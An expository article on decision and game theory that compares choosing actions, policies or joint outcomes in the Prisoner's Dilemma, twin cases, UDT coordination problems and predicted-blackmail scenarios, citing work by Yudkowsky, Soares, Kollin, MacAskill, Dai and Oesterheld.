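# Choosing policies or joint outcomes instead of single actions in decision theory

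## Actions, policies and joint outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory does the same for agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In both fields the agent usually chooses a single action, such as accepting or refusing an offer. Some theorists argue that it should instead choose a policy, which fixes an action for every situation the agent might observe, or a joint outcome, which specifies what every player does. The change matters most in games where each player picks the better action for himself and all of them end up with a result they dislike. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

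Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each must decide without learning what the other has done.

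### The payoff table and the defection trap

Silence is the cooperative move (C) and confession is defection (D). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses the payoffs in the table below. The first number in each cell is the payoff to Row, the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to Column, who picks the column. If Row cares about Column's welfare, Row's payoffs already include that concern, so the numbers need not represent selfish interests.

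| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column plays C, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column plays D, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets 1 more by defecting in either case. A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player, so D is Row's best reply to both of Column's moves. Game theorists say that D strictly dominates C. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. The argument uses only Row's own payoffs, so Row can follow it without believing that Column is rational or knowing Column's payoffs.

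A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is either outcome with a lone cooperator, because the cooperator could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only one, even if players can choose at random, because defecting gives a higher expected payoff than cooperating whatever the probability that the other player cooperates.

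So two players who each reason soundly about their own interests get 1 each, though both would prefer the 2 each from mutual cooperation. This is the defection trap. The players could not improve on mutual cooperation by tossing a fair coin to decide which of them defects alone, as that would give each an average of 1.5. Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the dilemma as a counterexample to the claim that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics object that a true Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium, so the "problem" of getting rational players to cooperate in it is unsolvable. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation above the payoff for lone defection makes the problem solvable, but it turns the game into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Proposals about policies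 and joint outcomes keep the payoffs the same and change what the player chooses, or how the player works out what would follow from that choice.

### Three ways to evaluate a choice

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act that would cause the best outcome. Column's move does not depend causally on Row's, so Row assigns a fixed probability *p* to Column playing C. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more for every value of *p*, so Row defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the principle as a preference for efficacious acts over auspicious ones, meaning that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

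Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead tells Row to choose the act that would be the best news. Row needs two probabilities, *q* that Column cooperates given that Row does, and *r* that Column cooperates given that Row defects. Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting 1 + 2*r*, so Row cooperates when *q* exceeds *r* by more than one half. If Column is a stranger whose behaviour Row's choice doesn't help predict, *q* equals *r* and Row defects. The usual objection to EDT is that an act can be evidence for an outcome without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. The philosopher David Lewis charged that EDT leads people to manage the news when they ought to be managing events.

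Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An agent that follows FDT asks, "Which output of this decision procedure would lead to the best outcome?" In the formal versions of CDT and FDT, the agent changes one variable in its model of the world and traces what follows. That variable is the physical act in CDT and the procedure's output in FDT. Changing the output also changes everything that depends on it, including the choice of another player who runs the same procedure. If Column's choice has no such link to Row's procedure, FDT and CDT agree and Row defects.

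FDT remains in dispute. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, defends it. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for another journal, argues that FDT's account is wrong. FDT's proponents acknowledge that they have no general method for finding out what depends on a procedure's output, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory.

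The disagreement starts with the idea of a best reply. Row's best reply is found by holding Column's move fixed and varying Row's, but followers of FDT deny that Column's move should always be held fixed. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) records an exchange on this point between Nate Soares and an unnamed game theorist. Soares argues that nobody can identify a best reply without first saying what would follow from each available choice. He thinks that when game theorists assume the players know one another to be rational, they are in effect assuming it is common knowledge that everyone follows CDT. If the players were known to follow FDT instead, he says, they would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The game theorist doubts that any decision theory is at fault, and thinks that game theorists have not considered problems with highly accurate predictors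 but would get the right answer once somebody stated such a problem precisely.

Soares's reading of the Prisoner's Dilemma has some support in the literature. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno cites William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who both treat the independence of the players' choices as part of what it means to represent a game as a table like this one. But Bonanno also shows that the case for defecting depends on that assumption. He calls a choice rational when it is optimal given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. Suppose Row believes that Column will cooperate if Row cooperates and defect if Row defects. Row then expects 2 from C and 1 from D, so cooperating is rational by this definition. Anyone who calls Row irrational has to find fault with the belief. The standard objection is that Row must be assuming some causal influence over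 Column, which is impossible when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Row's defenders appeal to the symmetry of the game or to some special similarity between the two players.

### Four things a player might choose

The simplest thing a player can choose is an action, a single move in the game, such as Row playing D.

A policy specifies which action an agent would take for each observation it might make. In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, the players observe nothing before they move, so Row has only two policies, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. If each player first sees a lamp that is either green or red, Row has four policies, including "cooperate on green, defect on red". With *n* possible observations, Row has 2<sup>*n*</sup> policies. Soares and Fallenstein call it "policy selection" when an agent ranks its policies, picks the best, and only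 then looks up the action for what it has seen. They argue that such an agent can always reproduce the behaviour of one who waits for the observation and then picks the best action, while the reverse is not true. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, includes this idea, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies.

Policy selection does not by itself prevent mutual defection. If Column's move has no connection with Row's policy, defecting gives Row a higher payoff on both green and red, so Row's best policy is to defect on both.

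A response rule maps the other player's action to one's own. There are four in this game: always cooperate, always defect, do what the other does, and do the opposite. The third is attractive because it would remove Column's temptation to defect. If Row could carry it out, and Column knew this, Column would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

If Column moved first, Row could see the move and respond to it, but in a simultaneous game Row can follow the rule only by predicting Column's move or by gaining access to the reasoning that will produce it. The philosopher David Gauthier called a player "transparent" if others can see his intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma suggests that we are at least "translucent", because we often predict one another correctly, and that firms and countries that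 must deliberate in public may be more transparent than individuals.

Once Row has a forecast of Column's move, the forecast is an observation like the colour of the lamp, and the response rule is an ordinary policy for acting on it. The rule can give Column a reason to cooperate even if the forecasts are imperfect. Suppose Row predicts correctly with probability *a*, whichever move Column makes, and then plays the move it predicted. Column gets 2*a* on average by cooperating and 3 − 2*a* by defecting, so Column does better by cooperating when *a* is above three quarters. This leaves aside the case in which Column's move also depends on a forecast of Row's, which makes the two rules circular.

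A joint action profile lists one action for every player, so here it is one cell of the table, such as (C, C). Unlike an action or a policy, a profile has a component outside Row's control. In (C, C), Row can play the first C, but only Column can play the second. Choosing a profile therefore means comparing whole cells, picking one, and playing one's own part in it. Profiles are standard in game theory. Bonanno defines a game partly by the outcome of each profile and by how each player ranks those outcomes. But selecting a profile by some test other than whether a player could gain by changing only their own action is unusual. Row might pick (C, C) because it is better for both players than (D, D). Row then needs some reason to expect that Column will apply the same test and arrive at the same cell, because Row gets 0 if Row plays C and Column plays D.

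Whatever Row chooses, Row ends up playing either C or D. Anyone who proposes that Row choose a policy, a response rule or a profile must therefore explain what connects that choice to Column's move. The connection might be a prediction, a decision procedure that both players share, or a common standard for picking a cell. The proposer must also explain what stops Column from exploiting Row's choice.

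Answering one of these questions may not help answer the other. Row can follow the rule "always cooperate" without knowing anything about Column, but Column can then defect every time, getting 3 and leaving Row with 0. If Row imitated Column perfectly, their moves would always match and Row would never get 0, but Row cannot do this without knowing Column's move. Announcing an intention to imitate is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks why either player should expect the other to carry out such an intention if there is something to gain by ignoring it. In this game, if the announcement persuades Column to cooperate, Row gets 2 by keeping to it and 3 by defecting.

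## Playing against a copy or a near copy

Suppose Row and Column are psychological twins. They have the same information, rank the outcomes the same way and reason alike, and both know this. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, so neither can affect what the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with this case, the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Their version pays each player $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation and $1,000 for mutual defection, but its payoffs are ranked in the same order as the 2, 1, 3 and 0 in the table.

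A follower of CDT still defects. Knowing that Column is a twin can change Row's estimate of how likely Column is to cooperate, but defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever that estimate is. Column reasons the same way, so they get 1 each.

A follower of FDT treats the decision as a choice of what their reasoning will conclude. Column reasons the same way as Row, so if the reasoning concludes "cooperate", both cooperate and Row gets 2. If it concludes "defect", both defect and Row gets 1. Row therefore cooperates, and so does Column.

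### The formula for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as follows:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> E( *V* | do( FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a* ) )

*P* is the agent's probability distribution over ordinary facts, such as Column's move, and the outputs of mathematical functions, such as the value of 6288 + 1048. *G* is a graph whose arrows show which of these variables depend on which others. *x* stands for the agent's observations and is empty here because the twins see nothing before they move. *A* is the set of available actions, C and D, and *a* stands for either one. *V* is the agent's payoff, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability.

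The "do" operator sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables reached by following the arrows of *G* outward from it. "Argmax" then picks the action with the highest expected value.

FDT appears twice in the formula. On the left it is the action the agent takes. Inside the brackets it is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the one inside the brackets to distinguish the two. They argue that the circularity is harmless, because an agent can have a variable for an output without yet knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

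In the twin case, arrows run from the FDT variable to both Row's move and Column's. Setting the variable to C makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to D makes both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the formula gives C. The matching formula for CDT applies "do" to Row's physical act. No arrow runs from that act to Column's move, so changing the act leaves Column's move unchanged, and D gives Row the higher payoff. The two formulas also handle observations differently, but this doesn't affect the result here because there is nothing to observe.

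### Logical dependence

The arrow from the FDT variable to Column's move stands for what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, called logical dependence here. They illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. They don't need a common origin, since aliens at the far end of the universe could have built one. There is no such dependence if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

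This dependence removes two cells from the payoff table. Row can't get 3 by defecting against a cooperating twin, or 0 by cooperating against a defecting one, because a single function would have to return two different outputs for the same input. Only (C, C) and (D, D) are left. Row can choose between them by choosing an action, without needing a policy or a response rule. Row doesn't have to select a joint profile either, although the writer Douglas Hofstadter's "superrational" players narrow the table to the same two cells by assuming that all ideal reasoners think alike.

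The argument requires Row to reason about something impossible. If the function outputs C, it does so of logical necessity, so asking what would follow if it output D is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also think that people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. Still, the formula takes the graph as given, and although the arrows are easy to place for perfect twins, they are harder to place for most pairs of players.

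### When the match is imperfect

Now suppose that Column matches Row's move with probability *q*, whichever move Row makes. If Row cooperates, Row gets 2 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2*q*. If Row defects, Row gets 1 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is therefore better when *q* is greater than 3/4. At *q* = 0.9, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, and at *q* = 0.6 it is the reverse.

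The threshold depends on the payoffs. With the dollar amounts in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the same calculation favours cooperation once *q* exceeds 0.5005, because defecting while the twin cooperates earns only $1,000 more than mutual cooperation.

CDT rejects this calculation at every value of *q*, including 1, because it lets Column's probability of cooperating vary with Row's move. EDT accepts it whenever *q* is the probability Row really assigns to a match after learning Row's own move. Under FDT, the answer depends on why the moves match:

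| Why the moves match | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column runs Row's procedure but sometimes slips | Defect | Cooperate if *q* > 3/4 | Cooperate if *q* > 3/4 |
| A shared background gives both players the same leaning | Defect | Cooperate if *q* > 3/4 | Defect |

Some versions of EDT also defect in the second row. If Row can already sense its own inclination to cooperate or defect, it may learn nothing more about Column from the move itself.

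The first row follows the way Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem, which Lewis showed to have the same structure as the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. The prediction depends on the agent's decision function, apart from a 1% chance of error, so an FDT agent values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. If Column were an equally reliable twin, C would be worth 1.98 to Row and D would be worth 1.02.

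So FDT can cope with noise if the noise is added to a function both players share. It is less clear what happens when the players' functions differ slightly.

### Do near copies share a function?

The formula's "do" operator expresses a logical counterfactual, meaning what would follow if the function's output were different. Some of FDT's supporters hope to replace it with ordinary conditional probability, so that the agent calculates what to expect given that its function outputs *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this version but don't adopt it, because nobody has a formal definition of conditional probabilities that works for false logical sentences.

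Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that the choice between the two versions determines whether realistic agents cooperate. Real agents don't carry out FDT or UDT perfectly. They have limited computing power, so they sample some of the possible outcomes or rely on rules of thumb, and two agents will probably not take the same shortcuts. Strictly speaking, they then compute different functions, so an accurate graph needs a separate variable for each. Kollin draws an arrow from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, because each agent is trying to follow the theory. He draws no arrow between the approximations.

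If Row applies "do" to the output of its own approximation, Column's probability of cooperating stays fixed, so Row defects for the same reason a CDT agent does. If Row instead uses conditional probabilities, its output is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what Column will do. Row cooperates if that evidence is strong enough.

For example, suppose Row thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend C or D, and that each player independently follows it 90% of the time. Their choices match when both follow it or both fail to, so *q* is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and Row cooperates. If each followed it only 85% of the time, *q* would be 0.745 and Row would defect. Row must also be unsure what the ideal theory recommends. If Row already knew it recommended C, Row's output would give no further evidence about Column's, and conditional probabilities would favour defection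 as well. Kollin allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" one output from the other.

Kollin criticizes, among other things, a parenthesis in the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where Levinstein and Soares write that the twin will make the same choice because she is running "(a close approximation of)" the agent's algorithm. He finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. The paper does concede that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, and leaves that for future work.

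Kollin considers whether Row should allow for some chance that both players use exactly the same approximation. If that chance is *s*, and Column otherwise plays independently of Row, cooperating is better when *s* exceeds one half, whatever an independent Column would do. Kollin thinks the real chance is far too small, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference removes the link between the players' choices. He has a similar objection to the suggestion that the players might converge on one approximation because it stands out as the obvious choice. They would have to converge on it exactly, and a player with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to do so.

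Both players might also follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases like this one and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin objects that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard cases in exactly the same place, because he treats a decision procedure as one table of recommendations for every situation, so that two procedures that differ anywhere count as different. That seems too strict. Row needs to know what Column does in this game, so a disagreement about some unrelated problem shouldn't matter. *notes on can you control the past* takes the more relaxed view that cooperation requires two players to share only a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind.

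Lukas Finnveden suggested to Kollin that each player could act as if it were the ideal agent. The other player's approximation depends on the ideal theory, so each would think it had some influence over the other and would cooperate. Kollin replies that an ideal agent who met such a player would expect it to cooperate anyway, and would exploit it by defecting. Both players can reason like this, so both defect.

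A reader commenting below the post challenges the graph itself, arguing that agents add logical variables to their models to help predict the results of their decisions. The history of an agent's software doesn't dictate where the variables go, and agents who care about different things may place them differently. Row may therefore use a single variable for two nearly identical procedures and treat their differences as noise, which brings back the 3/4 threshold. I think this is a good reply to the claim that FDT agents must defect. But it gives Row no rule for deciding when two procedures are close enough to share a variable, and Row's choice between C and D may depend on that.

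Kollin concludes that there is no neutral measure of performance by which one decision theory beats another, and that conditional probabilities are preferable only for someone who wants robust cooperation with similar opponents. Even then, agents that approximate the theory badly might overlook the correlation and defect.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm a process runs?

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a more basic problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, and the two machines run different algorithms. If the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that the two physical processes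 can be interpreted either way and that there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. If so, there is also no fact about whether Column runs Row's algorithm, and FDT doesn't settle what Row should do.

An account of when a physical process carries out a computation might help, but MacAskill says that most existing accounts allow one process to carry out a great many computations at once. Some part of the US economy might have the same structure as Row's decision procedure. Row would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with Row's choice.

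MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there is none. His series of cases starts with a simple physical cause behind both players' behaviour and gradually turns that cause into something that models how they think. At some point a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation. EDT's recommendation also switches, at *q* = 3/4, but there C and D both have an expected payoff of 1.5, so the choice makes no difference. In MacAskill's series *q* could stay at 0.99 throughout, and by the calculation above the switch would then change Row's expected payoff by almost a full point.

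A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to do without a definition of "the same algorithm". It asks whether the agent can find a correspondence between its own decision process and some other process, meaning a way of relabelling inputs and outputs that makes the two agree. MacAskill's calculators pass this test, because adding or removing a minus sign turns one machine's answers into the other's. The correspondence can be partial. For the Prisoner's Dilemma it is enough that both players cooperate or both defect. The agent decides in four steps:

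1. It works out which action CDT recommends and what that action is worth. This is its baseline.
2. It searches for correspondences that are probably real.
3. For each one, it finds the policy that would pay best if its own choice also fixed the choice of the corresponding process. It weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT's model predicts.
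4. If the best of these policies beats the baseline, the agent adopts it. If none does, the agent follows CDT.

The search relies on ordinary checks. An agent can compare two pieces of code, or give both processes a wide range of inputs and look for disagreements. It can also use randomised trials to test whether a supposed predictor is tracking decisions or only something correlated with them, such as a gene.

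In the twin case, Row's baseline is to defect, which is worth 1 if Row expects the twin to follow the same baseline. Let *s* be the probability that the correspondence is real, and suppose Column defects if it isn't. Cooperating is then worth 2*s*, so Row cooperates when *s* exceeds one half. The result depends on how Row sets the baseline. If in Row's causal model Column had an even chance of cooperating, defecting would be worth 2, and cooperating couldn't beat that even with a perfect copy. Read literally, the four steps would then lead Row to defect against an identical twin, so they need a rule for which baseline to use.

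Pragmatic FDT handles the calculator example better than the worry about sharp lines. Its defence against that worry is that the recommendation should change wherever a usable correspondence appears or disappears. This also involves accepting that agents with different abilities to find correspondences will make different choices in the same game. That may be acceptable as practical advice, but it is less satisfying as an account of what makes a choice rational, which FDT was meant to provide.

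### Cooperating with similar policies

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models a game in which two "principals" each submit a policy to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number, possibly with some noise, that measures how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the policies might be able to detect that they came from the same code base. Because the principals are in an ordinary game in which each chooses a policy, the paper can use Nash equilibrium without settling how an agent should reason about its own copy.

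The simplest policies cooperate if the difference they receive is no greater than a threshold, and otherwise defect. This difference is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random amount, drawn separately for each player. Suppose this amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each principal gets 2.

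Row's principal could try to gain by lowering the threshold to 0.9. Both policies then receive a difference of 0.1 plus noise, and Row's policy cooperates 80% of the time while Column's cooperates 90% of the time. In this payoff table, a player gets 2 whenever the other cooperates and 1 more whenever it defects, so Row gets 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. Row gains 0.2 from its own defection but loses 0.2 from the defection this causes in Column. A threshold of 1 for both is therefore only barely an equilibrium, since Row loses nothing by making this change. If mutual cooperation paid 3 and lone defection 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, Row would lose by lowering its threshold.

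Two thresholds of 0 or below also form an equilibrium, in which both policies always defect. Which other equilibria exist depends on the shape of the noise. With the payoffs used here and bell-shaped noise, the two thresholds must be equal and can't lie above the peak of the noise. The policies then cooperate at most half the time, which gives each principal no more than 1.5.

The paper's main theorem identifies the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium in any two-player game under some measure of difference. They are exactly those that give each player at least the payoff it can secure even when the other player tries to keep that payoff as low as possible. In this table, that payoff is 1. To prove that such outcomes are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a pair of policies that play their parts in the outcome when the measure is 0 and punish the other player when it is 1. The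 measure is 0 only when both principals submit the prescribed policies. Policies that can read each other's full code support the same range of outcomes as policies that see only this single number.

That range is wide enough to include mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and a lopsided outcome in which Row always cooperates and Column defects a third of the time, giving Row about 1.33 and Column about 2.33. A further theorem rules out such lopsided results as the best equilibrium when the measure is more like an ordinary measure of similarity. The measure must be symmetric between the players and lowest for exact copies, and high readings must carry little information about the other policy. The theorem applies to symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two moves, as it is here. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium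 improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a more complex one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function, and a player cooperates more the closer that function is to a target function. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected fully. The networks received a noisy measure of how far apart their policies were and took turns learning a best reply to each other.

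In 26 runs that started from random networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents unless its opponent already does the same, and random networks don't. The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, with a standard deviation of 1.19, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04.

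The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparatory training, then cooperated less as they learned against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that practice against random opponents may not teach a network to recognise a well-trained opponent that will defect.

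## Copies that see different things, and a predicted blackmail

Two exact copies that see nothing before they move always make the same move, so an agent that chooses its own move also chooses its copy's. Copies that see different things can make different moves, and then it matters whether the agent chooses an action or a policy. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, found an example that revealed a flaw in the first version of the theory.

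An agent learns that someone has copied it and labeled the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and answers A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies have no conflict of interest, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose the copy with label 1 looks for the best answer to give on seeing a 1. It has to estimate how the other copy's answer depends on its own. If it expects the answers to match, A and B are both worth nothing. If it expects them to differ, both are worth $10. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to say A or B regardless of its own answer, both are worth $5. A and B tie in every case, so the copy needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the answer that comes first in the alphabet. The other copy reasons the same way about label 2 and uses the same rule, so both answer A and get nothing.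 Tossing coins would give them $5 each on average.

Now suppose that each copy ignores its label at first and compares whole mappings from labels to answers:

| Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, but this does no harm because the copies run the same program and so choose the same mapping. If they choose "A on 1, B on 2", the copy labelled 1 answers A, the copy labelled 2 answers B, and both get $10.

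This depends on the copies having the same program and the same preferences. Two different programs might list the mappings in different orders, and if the labels were a spade and a club instead of numbers, there might be no obvious order to agree on. Dai concluded that if logical dependence can't always lead copies of a single agent to a good result, it is unlikely to lead agents with different programs and preferences to a fair one. He suggested that it might be necessary to work from the top down, by specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then finding a way to get the agents to join.

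### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai's original theory is now called UDT 1.0, and the version that chooses whole mappings is UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both formally. The agent treats the world as a list of programs. A history *h* is a full record of how all of them might run, and *U*(*h*) is its value to the agent. The agent's function *M*, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of each history, supposing that the agent's algorithm behaves in a certain way. Here *x* is an input, *y* is an output, and *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs.

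| | UDT 1.0 | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | Outputs *y* for the input *x* just received | Whole mappings *f* |
| Probability of history *h* | *M*(*x*, *y*, *h*) | *M*(*f*, *h*) |
| Selection rule | *y*\* = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *M*(*x*, *y*, *h*) *U*(*h*) | *f*\* = argmax<sub>*f*</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *M*(*f*, *h*) *U*(*h*) |
| Output on input *x* | *y*\* | *f*\*(*x*) |

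Both versions are "updateless". Even in UDT 1.0, *M*(*x*, *y*, *h*) is the probability of *h* if the algorithm were to return *y* on receiving *x*, and the agent doesn't rule out histories in which it never receives *x*. UDT 1.1 adds coordination between the agent's responses to different inputs. Dai had assumed that optimising each output individually would produce the best overall mapping, as he admits in a passage quoted in the later post *UDT1.01*.

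McAllister points out that Dai doesn't explain how *M* works. A designer could therefore make UDT 1.0 succeed in the example by supplying an *M* on which answering A on label 1 or B on label 2 leads to $10, and the other two answers lead to nothing. But the designer would then have solved the problem in advance and written the solution into *M*. UDT 1.1 needs only an *M* that reflects that a mapping fixes both copies' answers.

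Choosing a mapping takes more calculation than choosing a single output. With ten labels and two answers, there are 1,024 mappings to compare, while UDT 1.0 compares two outputs for the label it receives. But the comparison of mappings doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to repeat it.

The FDT formula given earlier also finds the best output for a single observation *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranges over policies, but they mention it only in two footnotes. They leave it out of the main text for simplicity, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents, and it doesn't affect any result in their paper. Dai's example is such a dilemma. The simpler formula has separate variables for labels 1 and 2, so an agent that sets the output for label 1 needn't change the output for label 2, and it can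 end up with the same tie as UDT 1.0.

### A blackmailer who predicts the answer

Policies also matter to an agent with no copy if somebody predicts what it will do. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail problem, an AI system has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only once quite sure that the agent will pay.

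If the agent waits until the virus is out and then picks the better action, it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. CDT and EDT both recommend paying at that point. The researcher can see that the agent reasons this way, and so releases the virus.

An agent that compares policies gets a different answer:

| Policy on seeing the virus | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
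|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse | Does nothing | $0 |

The agent therefore adopts the policy of refusing, and would stick to it even if it saw the virus. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to acting as if the agent can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction, since the researcher is predicting what the agent would do if it saw the virus.

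Refusing can be the better policy even if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher always blackmails an agent that would pay and, with probability *e*, mistakenly blackmails one that would refuse. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million × *e* on average, so refusing is better when *e* is below 2/3. At *e* = 0.1, the average loss from refusing is $15 million. If the researcher also misses some blackmail opportunities, and blackmails each agent that would pay with probability *d*, refusing is better when *e* is less than two thirds of *d*. A researcher who can't tell the two kinds of agent apart blackmails both equally often, so paying is the better policy.

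The threshold is much lower when paying is cheap. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and whose threat would cost the agent $1,000,000, which puts the threshold at 0.1%. With an error rate of 0.09%, an agent that refuses loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. It does so even with the letter in its hand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. Above the threshold it pays. (They give 0.011% as an error rate at which it would pay, which looks like a slip for 0.11%.)

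Policy selection can also help EDT avoid a costly mistake. In another problem from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the scandal is real asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is one and the agent will refuse. The agent learns all this from the request. An EDT agent that receives the request pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. If the agent instead compares policies before any request arrives, it sees that neither policy changes the chance of a scandal. Paying would cost it $100.2 million on average, and refusing would cost it $0.6 million.

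### Why CDT fails even when it chooses policies

A CDT agent would also like to be the kind of agent that refuses. If it expects someone to steal its source code tomorrow, it will pay today to bind itself to refuse, because changing its code will change the thief's prediction. One possible repair to CDT is therefore to have the agent compare the causal effects of whole policies, choose the best one, and then look up what to do. Soares and Fallenstein agree that this policy-based CDT solves counterfactual blackmail, but show that it fails if the researcher's information is older.

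In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent can modify itself after the researcher gets the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to work out whether the agent will modify itself and what it will do afterward.

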